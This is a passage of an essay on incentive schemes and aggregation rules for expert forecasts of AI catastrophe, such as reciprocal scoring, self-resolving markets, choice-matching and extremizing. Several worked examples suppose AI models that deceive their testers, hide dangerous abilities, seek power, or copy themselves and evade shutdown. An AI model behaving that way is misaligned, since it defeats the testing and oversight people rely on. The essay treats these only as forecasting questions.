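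When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, even hard-working ones have a reason to stay close to figures that everyone knows. Suppose a published survey puts the risk at 5%, while an expert's own research, taken alone, points to 25%. If she gives the two equal weight, she believes 15%. She expects her colleagues' research to point to 15% on average, and expects them to average it with the survey as she did, so she predicts that they will say 10%. To match them, she should say 10% too. But if they adjust their answers in the same way, they will say 7.5% on average, and further rounds of adjustment bring everyone to the published 5%. Lehmann cites a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen (2014) that rewarding agreement can at best reveal what everyone already knows.

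The model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this conclusion with two assumptions. Forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize, and they have no shared information to fall back on. A forecaster who reports f suffers a loss of

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²,

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the others' average, α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Her best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say:

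f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π).

If each expert's only information is her own research, the two expectations are equal and she reports honestly. The published survey changes this. If every expert cares equally about the truth and the prize, one who believes 15% reports about 11.7%. If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, she reports 9%. A larger prize may encourage experts to do more research, but it also draws their answers towards the published figure.

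### The trial of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures, and share and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for the most accurate forecasts under the Brier score. Another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group knew that the winners would be chosen at random.

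| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error of full range | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The errors are medians in units of the control group's standard deviation. Reciprocal scoring did as well as paying for accuracy on participants' best guesses, and slightly worse on the full range of values they thought possible. It beat the control group on both measures, so people can forecast well when their pay depends only on other forecasters.

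However, the trial tested an easier task than the XPT's. Lehmann points out that the participants were amateurs predicting a panel of proven experts rather than a team of equals. They may well have assumed that the panel's answers were close to the truth. AI experts have no panel that both camps would trust. The trial's questions also concerned the next few weeks and had plenty of public data, so few participants could have known anything the panel didn't. Lehmann does report more relevant evidence from Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who found that proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

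In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to predict each other's estimates of American Covid-19 deaths under various policies. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but the prizes rewarded similarity, and nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt.

### What happens to rare knowledge

The employee who has seen the safety test has to predict the other team's median. Suppose her own estimate is 10%, and she expects the other team's median to be 10% if that team learns of the test and believes it, and 3% otherwise. If she gives the first possibility a 10% chance, her best prediction is 3.7%, and the organiser would never learn her own estimate.

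Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a piece of evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams work well for evidence that is merely obscure, such as their example of an untranslated article in an uncommon language, but poorly for a company secret, because the chances aren't independent. If the secret leaks, many people hear of it, and otherwise nobody does. A forecaster who discovers the evidence also has to persuade enough of her teammates to move their median.

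Another remedy is "shadowing", which Karger and colleagues propose in their 2022 paper on existential risk. Forecasters answer each long-range question and also predict the other team's median answer. The employee could then give 10% as her own forecast and 3.7% as her prediction of the others, and the gap would alert the organiser that she might know something unusual. But the prize for a forecast about 2100 can depend only on the second number, so the organiser still gets her own probability simply by asking for it. The prize may improve that probability indirectly, since predicting careful forecasters takes much the same research as forecasting the event.

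### A market that settles at its own last price

If later forecasters could learn from the employee's answer, she would have less reason to hide what she knows. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market based on this idea.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own.
2. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market closes. With a 1-in-50 chance each time, it lasts for 50 forecasts on average.
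3. The organiser treats the last forecast as the truth and pays earlier forecasters according to how much each improved on the forecast before hers.
4. The last few forecasters, perhaps ten, receive a flat fee.

If the previous forecast was q₀, hers is q and the last one is r, her score is

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose the market stands at 3%, the employee says 10%, and each point of score is worth $1,000. If later forecasters infer that she has good evidence and the market closes at 10%, she earns $53. If they ignore her and it closes at 3%, she loses $37. She should say 10% rather than repeat 3% only if she thinks the others are at least 41% likely to follow her.

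In the theory, later forecasters always interpret an earlier forecast correctly, because everyone is rational, shares a common prior and knows what each forecast reveals. But a forecaster might exaggerate to mislead those who come after her. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by putting many other forecasters between her and the end of the market. Each brings independent evidence, so her influence is negligible by the time the market closes. The last few forecasters have too few others after them for this to work, so they receive a flat fee.

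The number of forecasters needed can be large. Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives a number of later forecasters that is certain to be enough to keep an expert honest, though fewer might do. It gives six if each expert's research has only two possible results, one 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and the other 1.5 times as likely if it isn't as if it is. It gives 271 if there are four possible results and the most alarming is about 1.8 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, because an expert with more possible results to choose from can tell smaller lies. In that second case, the formula wouldn't guarantee honesty from anyone on a panel of 100.

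The proof also requires that experts' evidence be independent once we know whether the catastrophe will happen. AI researchers share much of their evidence because they read the same papers. One advantage of the market is that forecasters earn nothing by all repeating the same number, since a repeated forecast doesn't improve on the one before. Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't tested the design, and called for experiments.

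Others have tested simpler markets that settle at their own closing price. Lehmann describes a randomised trial by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) in which online participants traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Each participant saw the market price and a few draws from the urn. Markets that closed at a random moment and paid the last price were as accurate as ordinary ones that paid according to the urn's contents. But very few participants passed the comprehension check, and they may not have noticed that the two kinds of market paid differently. Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared three such designs with an ordinary market and found them slightly less accurate. The study had only 78 participants, and on yes-or-no questions none of the three designs did better than chance.

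Lehmann mainly objects that nothing ties the price to the truth. In an ordinary market, a trader who knows that a price is wrong can wait for the outcome and collect. If the market pays its own closing price, she profits only if later traders move the price toward her estimate. A price of 3% or 30% could persist if traders expected it to. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that honesty is the obvious strategy when no other stands out, because people prefer to tell the truth. That seems reasonable for balls in an urn, where nobody has a reason to prefer one answer, but less so for AI catastrophe, where traders could settle on whatever figure was in the news.

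The organisers of a market for predicting whether psychology studies would replicate settled it at its final prices because the replications took so long, and none of the psychologists trading in it objected. Those prices correctly predicted about 75% of the replications. This is limited evidence that a market can work without an outcome, because the psychologists traded in the belief that the real results would decide their winnings.

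### Letting traders explain themselves

A probability reveals little about the reasons behind it, which can matter a great deal. Consider an AI version of an example from *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026). A model has behaved strangely, and the only possible explanations are deception, a software bug and bad training data, all equally likely. One engineer has ruled out the bug and another has ruled out the data. Each gives deception a 50% chance, although their combined evidence proves it.

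If the engineers exchange only their probabilities, the result depends on what each assumes about the other's evidence. They stay at 50% if they assume they have both ruled out the same thing, and go to 100% if they assume they have ruled out different things. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they end at 69%.

Osipov and Osipov combine a self-resolving market with an open chat. Every trader starts with the same amount of play money, and the market can't close until trading has stopped for an announced period. A random draw then decides the outcome, with the probability of "yes" equal to the closing price. If the market closes at 50 cents, "yes" has a 50% chance of winning. The organiser invites experts to post their evidence and to trade as if the truth would decide the outcome. Winners receive real rewards in proportion to their play money.

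An engineer who has ruled out the bug can buy "yes" at 33 cents and then post her proof. Once the others have checked it, the price rises to 50 cents. She has too little play money to hold the price up by herself, so she has to post the proof to make this profit, and the organiser gets her evidence as well as a price.

All this depends on traders being able to check one another's evidence. The basic model assumes that true claims can be proved and that unproven ones have no effect. Osipov and Osipov argue, without a full proof, that the market would also work under weaker assumptions. That may be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a particular model deceives its testers. But much of the evidence about catastrophe by 2100 consists of arguments that intelligent people have studied for weeks without agreeing. An expert who posted such an argument couldn't count on it moving the price.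 The company employee could prove her claim by publishing the test, but she might lose her job.

### Using a near-term event

Choice-matching pairs the unverifiable question with one that can be checked later. An organiser could ask experts whether they put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% or more. She would also ask them for the probability that, before 2029, an AI developer will announce that it shut down one of its own systems for trying to gain power. In 2029 she would score these forecasts with the Brier score. Half of each expert's pay would depend on their own score, and half on the average score of the experts who gave the same answer about catastrophe.

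Suppose those who say yes give the milestone a 30% chance and those who say no give it 10%. An expert who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for the yes group and 0.25 for the no group, so she wants to belong to the yes group. If a perfect score earns $100 and only half her pay depends on the group, saying yes rather than no raises her expected pay by $2.

This could also work for the employee, even if no one else knows about the safety test. If the test makes her think the milestone is more likely, she will expect the yes group to forecast it better, so she earns more by revealing her view of the catastrophe.

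The reward favors a false answer from experts whose long-term and short-term views don't fit the pattern. Someone who expects catastrophe only late in the century might say yes to the first question but give the milestone 10%. She would expect the no group to score better and would earn $2 by answering no. The same problem limits how finely choice-matching can distinguish estimates. If experts who put the risk at 5% and those who put it at 15% make the same milestone forecast, they have no reason to choose different answers.

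The choice of milestone is therefore critical. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview about the 2023 project on disagreement about AI, reports that the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks by 2100, so a question about that would have been useless for telling them apart. But the sceptics gave only about a 1% chance that an evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown. The concerned group probably gave a much higher figure, since this was one of the questions they expected to learn most from.

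Respondents may not see the connection the organiser has in mind. Lehmann describes a study in which Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) asked Warsaw residents what they would pay for new solar panels, and used donations to reforestation as the second question. In a separate survey, only 54% of people thought that those who would pay more for the panels would also give more to reforestation, and a quarter thought they would give less. Respondents also felt they understood the task less well under choice-matching. An organiser could check whether AI experts see the intended connection by asking a pilot group how they expect each side to forecast the milestone.

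### Finding events that matter

Conditional trees are a systematic way to look for such events. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows the forecaster's probability of catastrophe if each event happens and if it doesn't. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules, and eight superforecasters estimated how much they would learn from each.

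Their measure, the value of information, depends on both the size of the change in the risk estimate and the chance that it happens. For example, Karger said in the interview that a positive finding on self-copying AI would raise the sceptics' risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics considered such a finding so unlikely that they expected to learn little from the question.

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But even the best interview questions were only weakly informative. The top one, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet with an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible. The best one due by 2030, whether AI systems would do things like freeze many people's assets or keep them from voting, scored 3.6%. The best question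 from the platforms scored 0.3%.

These figures are rough because they come from only eight raters, all relatively sceptical. The experts seemed to prefer different questions, about AI's capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in making it safe, so one milestone may not suit both groups. The process also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews or help from language models.

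A conditional tree doesn't reward experts for honesty about the catastrophe itself. An organiser can score an expert's forecast that assets will be frozen, but not her statement "if that happens, I'd put the risk at 5%". The organiser can only do what McCaslin and colleagues propose, which is to return in 2030 and check whether the expert's estimate changed as she predicted. If the expert said that an event would triple her estimate, and the event happened but her estimate stayed the same, the organiser would have a reason to distrust her other conditional forecasts.

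### Mixing questions with and without answers

Full Accuracy Scoring rates forecasters by applying a proper scoring rule to questions with known outcomes and proxy scoring to the rest. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tried it on data from two past tournaments. It was better than past records alone at predicting which forecasters would be most accurate, especially when few outcomes were known. But proxy scores predicted accuracy extremely well in one tournament and barely at all in the other, and Lehmann found no explanation for the difference.

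The tournaments' questions were all eventually resolved, so the researchers could check whether agreeing with the crowd was a sign of skill. That check isn't possible for forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Most of the XPT's questions were still open in mid-2025, so a full accuracy score would have depended mostly on agreement with other participants, and the employee's 10% would have counted against her.

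Another option is to ask many questions and pay only for a random few that the organiser can check. The forecaster should then answer all of them honestly, as in Lehmann's example of studies that may or may not be repeated. The rewards have to be larger to make up for the unchecked questions, so if the organiser checks one in ten, each checked question needs to carry ten times the reward.

Rewarding forecasters on a random sample of questions works only if they can't tell which ones the organiser will check, and everyone knows that a question about 2100 won't be checked. The method suits questions that take a lot of work to settle but can be settled, such as how each of 50 AI systems would do in a safety test that takes a month to run. The organiser could test five of them at random, which would give experts a reason to study all 50. The results might also improve their estimates of the risk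 of catastrophe, but they would still get no reward for reporting those estimates.

### What the XPT's short-range forecasts showed

If people who are right about the near future were also right about 2100, organisers could pay for short-range accuracy and give more weight to the winners' long-range forecasts. The XPT is the best test of this so far. Its participants badly underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in 2022 they gave these probabilities to the results that AI later achieved.

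| Result achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four but worse on some other subjects, so they were no more accurate overall. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

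How much the AI results should change anyone's view of the risk depends on whether they count as one surprise or four. Suppose someone initially trusted the two groups equally and so put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 7%. On average, the experts gave these results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If all four results reflect a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, she should now give the experts' view a weight of 72%, which raises her estimate to about 9%. If the four were independent, the weight would be over 98% and the estimate nearly 12%. A single surprise seems closer to the truth, since the same advances in language models are behind all four. Even the smaller change is justified only if the group that better forecast AI's abilities also better understands its dangers.

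The institute found no sign that individual participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was linked to their estimates of various risks by 2100; all the correlations were close to zero. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is irrelevant, because luck has a large effect on scores with so few questions, and nearly everyone in the tournament was fairly skilled to begin with.

The questions may also have favoured forecasters who expect the world to carry on as before. Individual participants failed to beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always makes that forecast will score well on such questions until a catastrophe happens. A panel that chose its most trusted members by these scores might select people for assuming that catastrophes don't happen.

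The next large group of XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Comparison with yes-or-no bets

| Method | What each expert provides | What sets her payment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal or proxy scoring | A probability | Other forecasters' median or average | Pays experts to leave out what others don't know |
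| Self-resolving market | A probability, after seeing earlier ones | The last forecast | Nothing ties the price to the truth |
| Choice-matching | An answer about catastrophe and a forecast of a milestone | The milestone, and how well others with the same answer predicted it | Views on the milestone may not match views on catastrophe |
| Bayesian market | Yes or no, then a decision to trade | The endorsement rate and a random price | Small rewards, and unreliable if experts belong to camps |
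| Peer betting | Yes or no | The endorsement rate and an announced price | The organiser has to know the right price |

Peer betting and the Bayesian market would also pay the employee to hide what she knows. The safety test changed her answer from no to yes on a question with a 5% threshold, but her colleagues haven't seen the test, so she expects no more of them to say yes than she did before. She would therefore still earn more by saying no. A self-resolving market would reward her honesty only if later forecasters took her seriously, and choice-matching would reward it only if the test had also changed her forecast of the milestone.

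## Combining the answers into one estimate

Even if every expert on a panel has studied the evidence and answered honestly, the organiser still has to turn a hundred different answers into one estimate of how likely a catastrophe is for a government to use. Tereick calls getting careful, honest answers the "incentive problem" and combining them into one judgment the "aggregation problem". A mechanism can solve the first without solving the second. Goel, Reeves and Pennock want a method that rewards honesty, adjusts for some experts being better informed than others, and works without knowing the outcome. In their account, proper scoring rules, prediction markets and the Bayesian truth serum each have only some of these features.

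### Three averages of the same five answers

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They say 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 10.5%, the median is 2% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.3%. The last method converts each probability into odds, multiplies the five together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

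Changing one answer shows what each rule is sensitive to.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 10.5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 10.5% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Highest answer rises from 40% to 80% | 18.5% | 2% | 3.3% |

Real panels have the same problem. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An organiser who picks her rule after seeing the answers can largely determine the estimate, so she should announce the rule beforehand.

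The mean is the right estimate for someone who thinks exactly one of the five experts has the correct probability but has no idea which one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, notes that in practice simple averages also often beat more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data.

Neyman's argument for the geometric mean uses the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing and gives that bed a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly proved that the monster is under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 49.98%. The geometric mean gives it 94.6%, because it gives far more weight to an expert's near-certainty that something is false. It also tends to be more accurate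 on real forecasts, according to studies Neyman cites.

Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the organiser combines the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one expert says 1% and another 40%, and then a safety test triples everyone's odds of catastrophe. If the organiser averages the two probabilities and then updates, she gets 44%. If the experts update first and she then averages their probabilities, she gets 35%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 20% in either order.

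A single expert can pull the geometric mean down as far as she likes, and an answer of zero makes the whole panel's estimate zero. The median protects best against experts who exaggerate to influence policy, since no one person can move it far. But it throws away information. In the example, the median would still be 2% if the two most worried experts had both said 90%.

### Pushing the average away from the starting point

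All three averages lie between the lowest and highest answers, which can be a mistake when experts know different things. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose bias could be anything, so two experts initially give heads a 50% chance. Each sees one flip come up heads and raises their estimate to two-thirds. That is correct if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, together they have seen two heads in two flips, and the correct answer is three-quarters.

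Forecasters call the correction for this "extremizing". The organiser measures how far the average is from the experts' shared starting point, in log odds, and moves it further in the same direction. If the experts' evidence is completely independent, she should add up all their updates from that starting point. Real experts' evidence overlaps, and Neyman reports that doubling the average update worked well on past forecasts.

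For AI catastrophe, the difficulty is the starting point. The table shows what doubling does to the geometric mean of the five answers above.

| Assumed starting point | Average before extremizing | After extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

The same five answers give results that differ almost a hundredfold, depending on the probability the experts are assumed to have started from. If they started at 50%, their answers are strong evidence against a catastrophe, but if they started at 1%, their answers are evidence for one. The rival camps disagree about where to start, so an organiser who extremizes has to take a side in the dispute she is trying to measure. I therefore expect extremizing to help far more with questions about the near future, where it is easier to agree on a starting point, than with this one.

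How much each expert knows also matters, as *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash) emphasises. Suppose one engineer has seen a safety system fail once in 10 trials and another has seen it fail 20 times in 1,000. Their estimates are 10% and 2%, which average 6%, but their combined records show a failure rate of 2.1%. The organiser can calculate the combined rate only by asking for the number of trials as well as the percentages, and nobody can count an expert's evidence about 2100 in this way.

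### What threshold answers reveal

A Bayesian market or peer betting would give the organiser endorsement rates instead of probabilities. Suppose 90% of experts say the risk is at least 0.1%, 65% say at least 1%, 45% at least 5%, 30% at least 10% and 8% at least 50%. Subtracting each rate from the one before gives the share of experts in each range.

| Expert's probability | Below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 5% | 5% to 10% | 10% to 50% | 50% or more |
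|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 22% | 8% |

The median must be between 1% and 5%, because more than half the panel is above 1% and less than half is above 5%. The mean could be anywhere from about 7%, if every expert is at the bottom of her range, to about 22%, if every expert is at the top. The geometric mean of odds has no limits, since someone in the lowest range might put the probability at exactly zero and someone in the highest might put it at 100%.

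Most of the uncertainty about the mean comes from the 22% of experts whose estimates fall between 10% and 50%, so one more threshold in that range would help. If 18% of experts said the risk was at least 20%, for example, the mean would have to be between about 8% and 18%. More thresholds at the low end would hardly reduce the uncertainty about the mean, but they would matter for the geometric mean.

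Averaging endorsement rates from across the whole scale gives a close estimate of the panel's mean probability of catastrophe, although a single rate is not itself a probability of catastrophe. If the organiser asked about every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, the average of the 100 rates would be within one percentage point of the panel's mean.

### Following the money

An average gives weight to every answer, even if one side has better evidence. *Follow the money, not the majority* proposes running a Bayesian market and trusting whichever side makes a profit.

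Suppose the statement is "an AI model now in use is hiding dangerous abilities from its testers". If it is true, 40% of experts will find enough evidence to say yes. If it is false, 10% will be misled into saying yes. Everyone knows these two figures and at first thinks the statement is equally likely to be true or false. An expert whose evidence points to yes then gives the statement an 80% chance of being true, so she expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%, of experts to say yes. An expert whose evidence points to no gives it a 40% chance and expects 22% to say yes. They trade a $100 asset at prices between $22 and $34.

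| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who say yes | 40% | 10% |
| What the majority says | no | no |
| Value of the asset | $40 | $10 |
| Buyers' average result per trade | gain $12 | lose $18 |
| Sellers' average result per trade | lose $12 | gain $18 |

Counting votes doesn't help here, but profits identify the right answer in both cases. No expert is sure whether the statement is true, so each expects an endorsement rate between 10% and 40%. The actual rate is always at one end of that range, and the experts who were right made predictions closer to it. Baillon and colleagues designed the method for events that will never be resolved, and Tereick's thesis proves that, if the assumptions hold, the method becomes almost certain to identify the truth as the panel grows.

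The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, uses the same idea without a market. As in the Bayesian truth serum, experts also predict one another's answers, and the organiser accepts the answer that is more common than the panel predicted. In the example, the average prediction is about 27% if the statement is true and 23% if it is false, so the organiser accepts the statement if 40% of the experts endorse it and rejects it if only 10% do.

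### Tests with urns and students

Tereick's thesis reports an online experiment that compared these rules on 935 American students. Each student privately drew a yellow or blue ball from one of two urns and guessed which urn it came from. For example, one urn might have 10% yellow balls and the other 40%. Then 473 students accepted or refused a bet on how many others would guess the same urn, and the other 462 predicted that number. Tereick repeatedly sampled groups of 100 answers and checked how often each rule identified the correct urn.

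| Rule | Tasks where the majority should be right | Tasks where most people should guess the same urn either way |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, students who bet | 99.7% | 53.8% |
| Majority, students who predicted | 95.7% | 51.0% |
| Surprisingly popular | 93.2% | 73.9% |
| Higher average profit | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Estimated profit, allowing for mistakes | 91.5% | 75.0% |

The plain comparison of profits did worse because students bet badly, accepting about 30% of the bets that were sure to lose if everyone was truthful. To deal with this, the last rule in the table uses all the accepted and refused bets to estimate the prices at which each side was willing to trade, then calculates the profits at those prices. It needs a fairly large panel, since its accuracy on the tasks where the majority should be right fell to around 75% with groups of 20.

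The published article likewise concludes that following the money outperforms the majority, but in 24 of its 30 tasks the majority could do no better than chance. In the other six, following the money did worse than the majority. The results for the students who bet suggest that following the money is the better choice only if the majority can do no better than chance on more than about 28% of an organiser's questions. The organiser can't tell which kind of question she has without knowing how experts' evidence relates to the truth.

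In the same experiment, about 88% of guesses matched the ball in both groups, although only the students who bet had a financial reason to guess truthfully. The payments therefore had no visible effect on honesty, but the profits were still useful for combining answers.

The gains look smaller outside the laboratory. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the surprisingly popular rule on football games, basketball games and the 2018 American midterm elections. It did slightly better than other rules when they applied it to knowledgeable respondents. Unlike information about urns, the information that sports fans and AI experts have doesn't come in two known proportions.

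Tereick also proposes a rule for small panels, in which each expert answers yes or no and states how many opposing answers would change her mind. The organiser accepts the statement as true if the number of yes answers exceeds the average of these thresholds. In the example of the deceptive model, 23 yes answers out of 100 should convince everybody that the statement is true. In theory, the rule performs better than the surprisingly popular rule in small groups, but it didn't in Tereick's experiment.

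### Pivoting away from what everyone knows

The rules based on surprise choose between two answers. Pivoting, a method from Palley and Soll (2019), uses similar predictions to correct an average probability. In the earlier example, experts give equal weight to a published survey, which puts the risk at 5%, and to their own research, which points to 25% on average. Their own answers average 15%, but they predict that their colleagues will say 10%. The survey has influenced every answer, so averaging them counts it a hundred times, when it should count once.

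The gap between the experts' beliefs and their predictions reveals the problem. The simplest form of pivoting moves the average belief away from the average prediction by the distance between the two:

15% + (15% − 10%) = 20%.

This estimate is closer to the 25% that the research supports. To reach it, the organiser would have to know that the experts gave the survey half the weight, and then double the correction. In practice she won't know this, and different experts will have given the survey different weights.

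### Shared mistakes and rival camps

Pivoting can remove the excess influence of a survey everyone has read, but neither it nor the other rules can detect an error shared by everyone's research. Suppose the statement about the deceptive model is false, so only 10% of experts should say yes, but a flawed study persuades a third of the rest. The endorsement rate rises to 40%, exactly what the organiser would see if the statement were true. Buyers profit and "yes" is surprisingly popular, so both rules give the wrong answer, while a simple majority vote would correctly give "no". Tereick adds that following the money won't work if experts form coalitions or discuss their private evidence publicly, as AI researchers routinely do when they publish. The market with open chat that Osipov and Osipov propose would at least let the organiser see when two experts were relying on the same study.

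Camps within the panel cause a different failure. Suppose half the experts are concerned and half are sceptical, and each camp has the expectations about colleagues assumed earlier. If 60% of the concerned experts and 10% of the sceptics say yes, the endorsement rate is 35%. The concerned experts predict 51% on average and the sceptics 10%, so the average prediction is about 30% and "yes" is surprisingly popular. Now suppose the sceptics learn what their colleagues think and correctly predict 35%. The average prediction rises to 43%, and "no" becomes surprisingly popular. The verdict reverses because the sceptics know more about the panel, even though no expert has changed her mind about AI.

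The same thing can happen with pivoting. Suppose sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at about 0% and concerned experts put it at 20%, so the average is 10%. If the sceptics predict a panel average of 1% and the concerned experts predict 15%, pivoting gives 12%. Once the sceptics correctly predict 10%, pivoting gives 7.5%.

Following the money is also harder to justify for questions about 2100, because its proof assumes that the experts' combined evidence would reveal the truth. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, so even a perfect summary of today's evidence might leave the probability at 5%. The organiser could use a threshold question instead, but then the profits may show only that opinion differs from what people expected. In the running example with 100 experts, buyers profit on average whenever the endorsement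 rate is above 31.8%. With 36 yes answers, the organiser would therefore side with the 36 experts who put the risk at 5% or more against the 64 who don't. That would be justified if the unexpectedly high rate meant that the worried experts had better evidence, but it could equally mean that worry had become fashionable.

### Reporting more than one number

When a panel splits into camps, a single figure can fail to represent anyone's view. In the 2023 project on disagreement about AI, the median of all 22 participants was about 2.2%, which fell in the gap between the two groups and matched no participant's answer. The median also depended on recruitment, since adding a few people to either side would have moved it into that side's range. A government would learn much more from separate figures of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. Separate figures are also more informative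 when a panel has lost more members from one camp than from the other.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that even one expert's view needs more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so our "belief" in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the sides she has seen, but that would hide that half the die is unknown.

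Belief in a catastrophe is the strength of the evidence for it, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance. Lohn points out that an expert who says 25% might have a belief of 25% and a plausibility of 25%, if she thinks she knows everything relevant. She might also have a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, if she has very little evidence and it is three to one against a catastrophe. He suggests also asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't.

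This could clarify some disagreements. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group, whose probabilities were 250 times apart at the start of the project, could have had the same belief in a catastrophe if they differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. He doesn't think their beliefs were the same, since their written reasons suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

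Combining the ranges is harder. Lohn considers two experts who give figures of 15% and 20%, and shows that the combined estimate depends heavily on what they meant by those figures.

| Interpretation of the two figures | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe, with the rest ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, and conflicting evidence is discarded | 4.2% | 4.2% |
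| The same, but conflict counts as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable, and both used the same evidence | 5.2% | 75% |

The first three rows treat the experts' evidence as independent. The 4.2% in the second row is lower than either expert's estimate because the calculation starts from 50%, so both estimates count as evidence against a catastrophe. With a starting point of 1%, the same two estimates would combine to 81%. Replacing probabilities with ranges therefore doesn't avoid the problem that made extremizing unreliable.

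Lohn acknowledges that the different methods can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. He cares less about accuracy than about helping experts communicate their uncertainty better, so the two extra questions may be worth asking even if nobody combines the answers.

### Why a decision may still need one number

A government that receives a range must still decide whether to act. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion. If the programme costs $10 billion, it is worth funding if the risk is above 0.1%. All three averages of the five experts' answers are well above that, so the government doesn't need to choose between them to make this decision.

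If the programme costs $500 billion, it is worth funding only if the risk is above 5%. The mean estimate of 10.5% meets that threshold, but the median and the geometric mean do not. A range from 3% to 32% doesn't settle the matter because it includes values on both sides of 5%. If the government decides the programme isn't worth the cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 5%, even if no official is willing to name a figure.

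There is a good argument for using the mean in this kind of decision. The programme's expected benefit is proportional to the risk, so it is worth $10 billion if the most optimistic expert is right and $4 trillion if the most pessimistic one is. A government that finds all five experts equally credible should average the five benefits, which gives about $1.05 trillion. But most of that comes from one expert's estimate of 40%, so the government would do well to find out her reasons before spending $500 billion.
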